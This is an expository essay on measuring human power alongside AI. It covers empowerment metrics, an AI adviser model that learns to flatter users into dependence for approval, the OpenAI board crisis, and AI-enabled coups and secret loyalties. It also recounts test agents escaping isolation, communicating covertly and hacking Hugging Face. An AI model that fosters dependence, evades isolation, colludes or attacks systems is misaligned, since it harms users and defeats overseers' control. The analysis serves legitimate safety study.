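An assistant trying to help one person can unintentionally reduce another person's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They measured the bystander's power by its *effective empowerment*, the amount of information its moves carry about the state of the grid three steps later. For example, a random choice between two moves carries one bit if the moves lead to different places and none if they lead to the same place.

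They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that moved at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
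|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bottom row shows the effect of the assistant's objective. The layouts and the assistant's abilities were the same in both columns, but the bystander was more than three times as likely to lose empowerment to an assistant that served the user's inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to freeze it. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it already allowed for a randomly moving bystander when it estimated the user's empowerment. Greater ability did not always make things worse for the bystander, because an assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

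Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight each person gets, and equal weights are only one possibility.

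The bystanders followed fixed rules, so the experiments do not show how well people could protect themselves by changing their behaviour. The results also depend on comparing each assistant with one that moves at random. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box where it is. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander, so Yang and colleagues count leaving the box there as disempowerment. If they had compared the assistant with one that did nothing, the bystander would have lost no power.

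## AI assistants and advisers: measuring the power people keep

Empowerment is an odd target for an assistant, because it is defined without reference to anything the user might want. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, and other researchers later proposed that AI systems could increase people's empowerment instead of guessing their goals. Under this proposal, the person holds the power, and the AI system is one of the other agents whose behaviour affects what the person can do.

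### Counting distinguishable futures

Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. A person acts, and an observer who sees only the later state of the world tries to work out what the person did. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the person's actions could carry to later states. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach, so a choice of four rooms gives 2 bits. If a lift goes to a random floor whichever button the passenger presses, the buttons give the passenger zero empowerment, even if every floor is pleasant.

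Unreliable controls fall in between. If each of a lever's two positions gives the intended result 90 percent of the time and the opposite result otherwise, empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

To calculate a person's empowerment, an analyst imagines them choosing actions at random, in the proportions that carry the most information about the resulting states. The person doesn't have to behave this way, so the score doesn't depend on their goals or skill. A beginner and a grandmaster facing the same chess position have the same empowerment. The score does depend on other agents, since a person can no longer reach the states behind a door once an assistant locks it.

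Yang and colleagues measured effective empowerment, which leaves out this maximum and uses the actions people actually take. They illustrate it with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key, and suggest that the key adds effective empowerment even if its owner chooses not to leave. By their formula, the key adds effective empowerment only if its owner sometimes uses it. Someone who could walk anywhere but takes the same walk every day scores zero, because an observer learns nothing new from the result. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it comes close to the exercise fallacy.

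### Influence over things nobody wants

Turner and colleagues compare empowerment with POWER and find two faults in empowerment. The first is that someone has to choose how many steps ahead to look, and this choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose a visitor starts in a hall, must enter one of three side rooms, and must return to the hall on the next step. After an odd number of steps, the visitor could be in any of the three rooms, so empowerment is 1.58 bits. After an even number, the visitor can only be in the hall, so it is 0. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values however far ahead one looks, whereas POWER approaches a definite value as the agent becomes more patient.

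The second fault is that empowerment is measured at one future moment at a time. For example, one restaurant might always serve fish after soup and beef after salad, while another lets customers choose each course separately. In both restaurants, each course taken alone offers 1 bit of choice, but only the second restaurant can serve soup and then beef. POWER can differ between the two because it adds up rewards over time. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on whole histories could deal with such cases.

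Oberman points out a weakness in POWER, which is high in a state where rewards arrive whatever the agent does, even though the agent controls nothing there. This is luck in Barry's sense, and empowerment correctly scores such a state zero.

However, measuring whole histories does not make empowerment sensitive to what people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an assistant that can connect a person's controls either to a board of seven switches or to four goals the person might have. With the board, the person can flip at most one switch at each of three steps. With the other connection, they can reach at most one of the four goals, at any of the three steps.

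| What the assistant connects | Possible histories | Empowerment | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | None |
| Four goals | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.7 bits | Any of the four |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would connect the switches, and adding more switches would widen the gap without limit. The example is artificial, but people could influence many details of the real world that they do not care about. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is.

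### Adding up the chances of success

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure from goals instead. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each possible goal, estimate the chance that the person would reach it if they tried. Later success counts for slightly less.
2. Raise each chance to a power ζ (zeta), which must be greater than 1, and add up the results.
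3. Take the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

goal-attainment power = log₂ (sum over goals of chance^ζ)

The exponent ζ makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. The tosses have four possible results, and the second person can give any one of them a probability of 1/2. With ζ = 2, the first person's sum is 1² + 1² = 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives 1 bit. The second person's sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

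| What the person can do | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose either of two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Choose either of two coin tosses, with four results in all | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Nothing, while chance picks one of four outcomes | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Heitzig and Potham's main argument for ζ = 2 comes from cases like the bottom row. A person who fully controlled which of the four outcomes occurred would score 2 bits. They think it natural that a person with no control should score equally far below zero when the outcome is entirely random, and only ζ = 2 gives that result. This argument from symmetry does not show that people value reliability to exactly that degree.

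The logarithm follows from another requirement, that if a person's life divides into two unconnected parts, their total power should be the sum of their power in each. If one part has three certain options and the other has four, there are twelve combinations, and the logarithm of 12 is the logarithm of 3 plus the logarithm of 4.

Because the formula adds chances instead of averaging them, listing an unreachable goal doesn't change the score, but splitting a reachable one does. If a person can certainly get either coffee or tea, their score is 1 bit. If the analyst counts coffee in a blue cup and coffee in a red cup as separate goals, the score rises to 1.58 bits, even though nothing in the café has changed. Thorstad's objection to counting states in Dreamland is similar. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the result, by mistake or through manipulation, when some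 goals come in more variations than others. They suggest deriving the list mechanically from the states in the model instead. That removes one choice, but the modeller still decides what counts as a separate state.

### Sixty-four options

Goal-attainment power covers every goal on the list, so it does not depend on what the person wants, but it does depend on how well they would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham intend this dependence, because an option that someone cannot find or use adds little to what they can do.

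They show the effect with a menu. A person has one option in mind and chooses from *k*, but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the person is E times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. The chance of picking correctly is then E / (E + *k* − 1), and this is the same for every option they might have had in mind. Each new option adds a goal but makes all the others a little harder to reach. The best number of options is:

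k = (E − 1) / (ζ − 1)

They write E as e^β, where β measures how accurate the person is. The table gives goal-attainment power in bits for three people with ζ = 2.

| Options on the menu | Never makes a mistake | E = 9 | E = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.34 | −0.47 |
| 64 | 6 | 0 | −2.92 |

A menu of eight options is best for the second person, and a menu of two is best for the third. The longest menu would give anyone 6 bits of empowerment, but it gives the second person no goal-attainment power. Replacing the holder therefore changes goal-attainment power even when the menu stays the same.

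This makes sense for an assistant meant to be useful, and it gives the assistant a reason to explain things clearly or teach its user. But the assistant has to rely on a model of the user's ability. If it mistook the second person for the third, it would offer two options instead of eight and leave that person with 0.70 bits instead of 1.34. Someone offered only two options might never get to show that they could manage more.

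Mistakes also affect how an assistant should take orders. Suppose a person gives or confirms the wrong instruction 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 percent. If the assistant acts at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the person may fail to confirm a correct order and have to start again. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

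### Whose power counts for more

An assistant that affects several people needs some way to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham use this formula, where ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the total favours people with little power:

combined power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × that person's power))

Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so their combined power is 0. If the first person falls to 0 bits, that person's term becomes 1, and combined power is lower than before however much the second person gains. With three people starting at 1 bit each, the other two could make up for the loss if both rose above 2 bits. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains to three other people who also started at 1 bit could not make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0.

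Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, but several of these are value judgements about how power should be distributed. Under one, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the total, as long as it does not reverse their positions. Under another, a person can lose so much power that no gain to an equally powerful person makes up for it. Under a third, adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged. Even ignoring people's names is a moral choice, though few would dispute it. The axioms do not fix ξ, so somebody has to decide how many people's gains can justify one person's loss. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

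By contrast, when Yang and colleagues tried to stop an assistant from disempowering a bystander, they maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which allows any loss to the bystander if the user gains more. They also prove that a bystander ends up with less empowerment under one assistant than under another if the first more often takes actions that help the user and harm the bystander, and the extra harm outweighs whatever the bystander gains from its other actions. This can happen without any hostility. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few good meeting rooms, making it harder for other teams to plan their work.

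Heitzig and Potham leave out a person's power over other people. If one person can block another's plans, the second person's score is lower, but the formula does not record who was responsible. A society where everyone scores 3 bits could therefore have the same total whether people live independently or each relies on permission that a neighbour always gives.

### Guessing the goal from the outcome

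In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that empowerment and goal-attainment power are connected through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is how much an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The observer learns 2 bits if each of four equally likely goals leads to a different result, and nothing if the person behaves the same way whatever their goal.

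The theorem puts the quantities in order:

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

The first step holds because success makes goals easy to guess. If no outcome satisfies two goals at once, an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got will be right at least as often as the person succeeds. Guessing that accurately requires a minimum amount of information, which is the floor. The second step holds because a goal can influence the world only through what the person does. The third holds because empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

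High goal-attainment power therefore guarantees some revelation and some empowerment, but neither guarantees goal attainment. The board of seven switches is the first counterexample, with 9 bits of empowerment and no revelation. The second is like a drinks machine with one button for coffee and one for tea, which works 90 percent of the time and otherwise produces nothing. If somebody swaps the wires, the coffee button produces tea and the tea button produces coffee. An observer who knows the wiring learns 0.9 bits about the customer's goal in either case, but customers get the drink they want 90 percent of the time with the original wiring and never with the swapped wiring.

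A customer who noticed the swap could press the other button and have as much power as before, so the zero results from the customer's ignorance as well as the wiring. Empowerment is the same for both machines because it measures what the buttons could do for someone who understood them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations with eight possible actions and five outcomes each, divided into 1,000 groups of 50. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and revelation ranked the same situation highest in 58 percent of groups, and revelation and the floor did so in 42 percent. Random picks would agree only 2 percent of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. But the simulations also favoured agreement, because every outcome was something the person might want and no wires were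 swapped.

For anyone who monitors an AI service, the most practical result is a second floor on revelation, which requires only two statistics: how often users get what they were trying to get, and how often an outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random. Suppose there are four goals, and every outcome satisfies exactly one. If users succeed 90 percent of the time, revelation must be at least 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If they never succeed, it must still be at least 0.42 bits, because an observer could rule out the goal that the outcome satisfied. A regulator who looked only at the number of bits could therefore mistake reliable failure for a modest amount of control. The success rate would be more informative, although someone would have to record what each user was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using this floor to train a system, since that would corrupt it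 as a measurement.

### An adviser that can only talk

Goal-attainment power includes what people can do with an AI system's help, so a person can score highly while depending completely on the system. Heitzig and Potham find that a machine designed to increase this kind of power would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would end its help permanently. They suggest having the machine assume that it might break down or turn against people, so that it avoids making them too dependent.

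Oberman starts from the worst case, in which an AI adviser can only send messages and the person is free to ignore them. Each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they had already planned. Oberman's example is a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, finds that they are usually right, and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone.

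Oberman defines power differently for the two sides:

- **The person's power** is what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For each possible goal, the person chooses the best plan they can, and we then assume that the adviser sends the worst possible messages.
- **The adviser's power** is how far it can move events from the default, meaning what would have happened without it. We look for the messages that would most change the probabilities of what the person does and what follows.

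Suppose a person can do a hard task worth 1 to them or an easy one worth 0, and by default, without advice, would always do the hard task. They follow advice 30 percent of the time. If an adviser always recommended the easy task, the person would do it in 30 percent of rounds, so they can guarantee only 0.7 per round. The adviser's power, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3. This is also Dahl's M, the difference the advice makes to the probability that the person does the easy task. Oberman treats the default as the "otherwise" in Dahl's definition.

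The two numbers add up to 1 in this example, but they don't have to in general. If one adviser can get a town to paint its bus shelters green and another can get it to close its hospital, each with probability 0.3, they have the same power by the second definition because they move the probabilities equally far. But residents who care about their health lose much more of what they could guarantee to the second adviser. Oberman uses separate definitions because people want to know what they can still secure, whereas anyone assessing a threat wants to know how much the adviser could change, including by destroying things. If we measured the adviser by how well things could turn out, we might credit it with the person's own resourcefulness.

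If the adviser is benevolent and always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1 in every round. They can still guarantee only 0.7, because they would follow bad advice just as readily. Oberman's use of the worst case over messages follows Pettit's account of domination, in which a kind master still has the power to interfere. Neither definition therefore gives a different result if a hostile adviser replaces a friendly one, as long as the person trusts both equally. Goal-attainment power could collapse then, because it depends on what the AI system actually does.

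Oberman's measure also treats the person's skill differently, by assuming that they choose the best plan available. Making mistakes therefore does not lower their score, but being easily persuaded does. Two equally capable people with the same adviser have different amounts of power if one follows its advice 10 percent of the time and the other 60 percent.

Greater reliance never increases what a person can guarantee for any goal, as long as the adviser could recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Reliance can therefore lower the person's position in the inclusion order, which ranks positions by the futures they offer, but never raise it. Many people would object that following a good doctor gives them more control over their health. Oberman's model leaves out part of this benefit because it lets the person obey or ignore the advice, but not use it to make a better plan of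 their own. Outside the model, a driver unexpectedly told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Reliance changes over time in this model, and the adviser can influence it. In each round, the adviser gives either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that encourages the person to depend on it, perhaps by flattering them. Its reward is the person's approval. People who rely on the adviser question its answers less and approve of them more, so encouraging dependence lowers approval now but raises it later.

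In Oberman's main example, the encouraging message lowers approval by 0.1 and raises reliance by 1 percent of the remaining distance to full reliance. Approval rises by 0.01 for each percentage point of reliance. Each round counts for 5 percent less than the one before. Reliance starts at zero, does not fade during a session, and returns to zero when the session ends.

If the adviser sends a message encouraging dependence in the first round, it gains 0.01, before discounting, in every later round. In a fifteen-round session, the fourteen later rounds add up to a discounted gain of 0.097. This is less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending the message, so its best policy is always to give the most helpful answer. With a sixteenth round, the gain rises to 0.102, and the adviser does better by encouraging dependence.

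With sixteen rounds, only the first message is worth sending, and it raises reliance by one percentage point. If the relationship continues indefinitely with the same numbers, the best policy is to encourage dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47 percent of the time. If later rounds lose 1 percent of their value instead of 5, the adviser continues until reliance reaches about 90 percent. The same adviser, with the same reward for approval, can therefore be harmless in short sessions but steadily increase its power in long ones.

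An adviser's power can grow as a person comes to rely on it, so officials who test it only once can miss that growth. On the first day, the person ignores the adviser and its power is zero. Every later message can also pass a check on how much it changes by itself, because the person's reliance at that point limits its effect.

### Caps, resets and lost skill

Oberman considers two safeguards that do better. A *cap* keeps reliance below some level whatever happens in the conversation. If the cap is 20 percent, the person in the example can always guarantee at least 0.8 per round from then on. But a cap does not undo past harm, and some losses are permanent. Suppose the person follows advice 20 percent of the time, and the adviser recommends in every round that they sell a house they could never buy back. The chance that they still own the house after twenty rounds is about 1 percent.

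A *reset* wipes the adviser's memory and returns reliance to its starting level. In the example, resetting after every fifteen rounds removes the adviser's reason to encourage dependence. But it doesn't limit reliance that builds up within a session for other reasons, and the person loses any benefit of having an adviser that remembers them. In practice, reliance may also survive a reset, because the person's habits aren't stored in the adviser's memory.

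The model does not cover advice that changes what people want, which Lukes would count as the third dimension of power. In it, people's unaided ability also stays the same. Oberman notes that this ability can fade with disuse even if the adviser does nothing to encourage dependence, and that neither safeguard would bring it back. A driver who has followed the assistant's directions for a year may decide to trust it less and still be unable to find the way. Oberman therefore compares what people can now secure with what they could have achieved when they first met the adviser. A comparison with what they can do unaided today would show a smaller loss as their own abilities got worse.

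## OpenAI's board in November 2023: who holds an institution's power

People who come to rely on an adviser can lose power without losing any rights, and a board that relies on its company's staff can lose power in the same way. On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within four days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were about to lose their seats.

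### Five days

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as the governing body for everything the company did. Most directors were independent, and they owned no shares. Microsoft had pledged to invest $13 billion but had no board seat.

Until that Friday the board had six members, including Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. The other four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit, as Fortune (2023) reported.

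Murati wanted Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, took over from her. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and promised to keep working with OpenAI (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

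On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the directors a letter telling them to resign and reinstate Altman. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", as Windows Central (2023) reported. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever had changed sides, so only three directors still refused. They agreed to reinstate Altman on Tuesday, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay on the new board.

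The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The firm also found that the directors had not realised the dismissal would "destabilize" the company (Fortune, 2024).

### Votes and alternatives

If we read power from the rules, the directors had all of it. Four of them voting together could remove Altman whatever anyone else did. The employees had no votes, so a power index would give them a score of zero, as it does for Luxembourg in 1958.

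If we measure power by dependence instead, as Emerson did, the employees were much more powerful than the directors. The directors could not have replaced 747 employees in a week, whereas the employees hardly needed OpenAI once they could do the same work at Microsoft. Microsoft's offer gave them this alternative without changing anyone's legal rights.

Both measures are right, but they measure power over different outcomes. The directors could decide who was chief executive, but not whether anyone would work for that person. The employees could not reinstate Altman themselves, so they had to write to the directors.

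The employees' power also depended on what the directors wanted. In their letter, the employees alleged that the board had said destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Noam Brown, a signatory, warned that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", but this would not frighten a director who was content to see the company close. Microsoft's offer made the threat harder for even such a director to dismiss, because the employees might have continued the same research at a company with no nonprofit in charge.

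We don't know how many of the signatories would have left. The letter said only that they "may choose to resign", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, and the directors gave in before anyone had to decide. As with the steel company in Gary, the outcome depended on what the other side believed would happen.

### The office, the person and the organisation

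Altman, Murati and Shear all served as chief executive within five days. Each could presumably give the same instructions and sign the same contracts, but only Altman had the loyalty of nearly the whole staff, and he kept it while he held no office. Lyndon Johnson wrongly expected to keep a similar loyalty in 1961, when he tried to go on leading the Senate's Democrats from outside.

The power of the chief executive's office passes to a successor at once, but Altman's personal power did not pass to Murati or Shear. The organisation's power was separate from both. It lay in OpenAI's models, money, contracts and trained staff, which belonged to no chief executive. Altman could not have built a leading model alone, but he could have taken much of the organisation's ability with him, and this gave him power over the people who had dismissed him.

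So when someone says that "OpenAI" is powerful, we need to know whether they are holding fixed the organisation or its board. The organisation was about as powerful on the Wednesday as it had been a week earlier. The board still had the same legal powers, but everyone had now learned how little the directors could do with them against the staff's wishes.

### New rules, mostly the same people

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them. It keeps these rights as long as the Foundation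 holds a special class of shares, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up.

When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the Group, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A measure of power based on ownership would therefore rank Microsoft slightly above the Foundation, even though the Foundation chooses every director.

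Ownership does give the other shareholders some power. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that they can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes matched the stakes at closing, the other shareholders had 74 percent, enough to remove directors without the Foundation's support, but they needed Microsoft because the rest had only 47 percent.

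According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security issues. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The OpenAI Foundation's board formally supervises the Group's board, but most of the same people, including Altman, sit on both. At first the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, who also has no vote on the Group's board. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, this meant that two of the Foundation's eleven directors had no such vote. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI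 restructure* reports that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

Not For Private Gain argues that the right to dismiss the Group's directors would be effectively meaningless if the people who held it were loyal mainly to the Group. Braham and Holler would answer that not wanting to use a power is different from lacking it, and that nine outsiders in the same seats would have the same right. But the present directors would have to choose those outsiders, and if they never do, the right may last for decades without restraining anyone.

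The safety committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays to models and had met no resistance. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. The committee's part-time members therefore depend on the company to tell them what they might need to stop.

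This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. As early as May, staff had noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages but had not understood what it meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody had, then on Pettit's account the committee had the legal right to step in but not the power, like an heir who has not yet heard about the inheritance.

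The rules could change again. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Under the memorandum, the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the Group's directors.

### When a group is one agent

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation, the Group and up to 100 unidentified parties as defendants. It blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory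 had found.

People who sue an organisation treat it as something that can make decisions. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that has beliefs and aims, and acts on its beliefs to pursue its aims. A group is an agent if it is organised so that it can do this reasonably consistently. A company with a working board may therefore be an agent, but a crowd at a bus stop is not.

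It is harder for a group to be consistent than it sounds. Suppose three directors have to decide whether a chief executive misled them, whether misleading them would justify dismissal, and so whether to dismiss the executive.

| Director | Did the executive mislead us? | Would that justify dismissal? | Should we dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
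| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for dismissal and a majority rejects the dismissal. The board could avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and accepting the conclusion that follows from them. It would then dismiss the executive even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty is general. No procedure can guarantee consistent results if it treats all members alike, decides every question by the same rule and accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members. A group that stays consistent will therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a mind of its own in a modest sense, though it consists only of its members and the way they are organised.

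On this account, a board can remain the same holder of power while its members change, as long as its procedures and commitments carry over. It is less clear whether OpenAI's board was the same agent after the reinstatement, since it kept only one of the four directors and abandoned their most important decision.

The main objection is that talk of group agents hides what the members are doing. Lars Moen argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023) that members vote strategically. In the example, the second director can see that voting on the two reasons will lead to a dismissal he opposes. If he answers "no" to the first question, against his real opinion, the executive stays. The board then officially holds that nobody misled it, although two of its three members believe someone did. We can explain this view only by looking at what one director wanted.

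Moen's objection is strong when we want to know who got their way, as in Dahl's corporation, where every policy came from the head of the sales department. The objection matters less when we want to know what an organisation could do, or who should pay for the damage, because the organisation keeps the models and the money whichever director prevails.

### Many copies of one model

An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which no company can do with a director. Whether these copies are one holder of power or thousands depends partly on what we call an individual. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. It is hard to say that it is the model, which takes part in many conversations at once, or one machine, since a conversation can move between machines. Chalmers favours something closer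 to a virtual instance that lasts as long as the conversation.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems with Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah that looks like a forest but grows from a single root system. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), he argues that our idea of an individual does not fit AI neatly. A system might identify with one conversation, with a character that appears in many conversations, or with the whole model, and "self-preservation" would mean something different in each case.

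Whether the copies act together matters more for measuring power. A committee of nine might decide by majority, with copies of one model in three of the seats. If everyone votes independently by tossing a coin, each member has a 0.27 chance of deciding the result. If the copies always vote alike, they have a 0.78 chance of deciding it together, and the chance for each of the other six members falls to 0.16. With five seats, the copies would decide every vote, which an official who counted them as five separate members would miss.

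Copies of the same model can vote alike without conspiring, because the model tends to give similar answers to the same question. But they can also work against each other. If a buyer and a seller negotiate through separate copies, and each copy follows its own client's instructions, the copies are no more a single holder of power than two lawyers from the same university. The developer may still have power over both sides if it can retrain the model or change its standing instructions.

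The Hugging Face attack shows that separate agents can become a group. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. They did not all run on the same model. In Lovett and Pettit's terms, the agents went from a merely potential team to a capable one when they found a way to communicate. Scoring each agent in isolation would have missed what they could do together.

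### A workforce that does not sign letters

If AI systems had been able to do the work of OpenAI's 770 employees in November 2023, the directors could have ignored the letter. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a much broader argument about leaders' dependence on other people in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, who have sometimes refused. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Leaders who could replace soldiers, officials and engineers with AI would not face such refusals.

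Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's leader could openly deploy AI systems that obey only them. Someone who helps build the systems could make them secretly loyal, and an army might adopt them without knowing whom they ultimately serve. Those systems might also pass the loyalty on to any later ones they helped train. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems that are far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

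Suppose a board dismisses a chief executive whose workforce is mostly AI. If the systems obey whoever holds the office, the dismissal takes effect immediately, and no workers threaten to leave for Microsoft, as OpenAI's did. If they obey the individual, the board keeps its legal authority but loses control of the workforce. The same rules could give the directors far more power than OpenAI's had in 2023, or almost none. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models not to assist coups, to let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and to share access to the most capable systems among several institutions.

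One reply is that leaders cannot rely on AI systems to obey. OpenAI's agents broke into its internal systems as well as Hugging Face's, so a leader who replaced human guards with such agents would be taking a considerable risk. That might stop a cautious leader, but a reckless one might still try, and the public would be no safer if the agents then ended up with the power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply differently in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capabilities from the power people allow it to have, and they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. If they are right, armies and ministries will still need people for a long time. But slow adoption gives less protection against a secret loyalty, which can spread as gradually as the systems that carry it. An AI company can also use its own systems without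 waiting for anyone else.

### Losing power when nobody takes it

A coup moves power from many people to a few. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could also lose power without any person or AI system trying to take it. They say that companies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well partly because these institutions cannot function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

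As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more of these tasks, each organisation has a reason to use it, and those that refuse may lose to competitors that use it. Wages would then make up a smaller part of the economy. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to reverse the trend.

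If the problem is a would-be dictator planning a coup, a law-abiding successor may solve it, at least for a while. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, replacing every executive and minister would change little, because the new ones would face the same competition. Lukes would probably call this a structural constraint rather than anyone's power.

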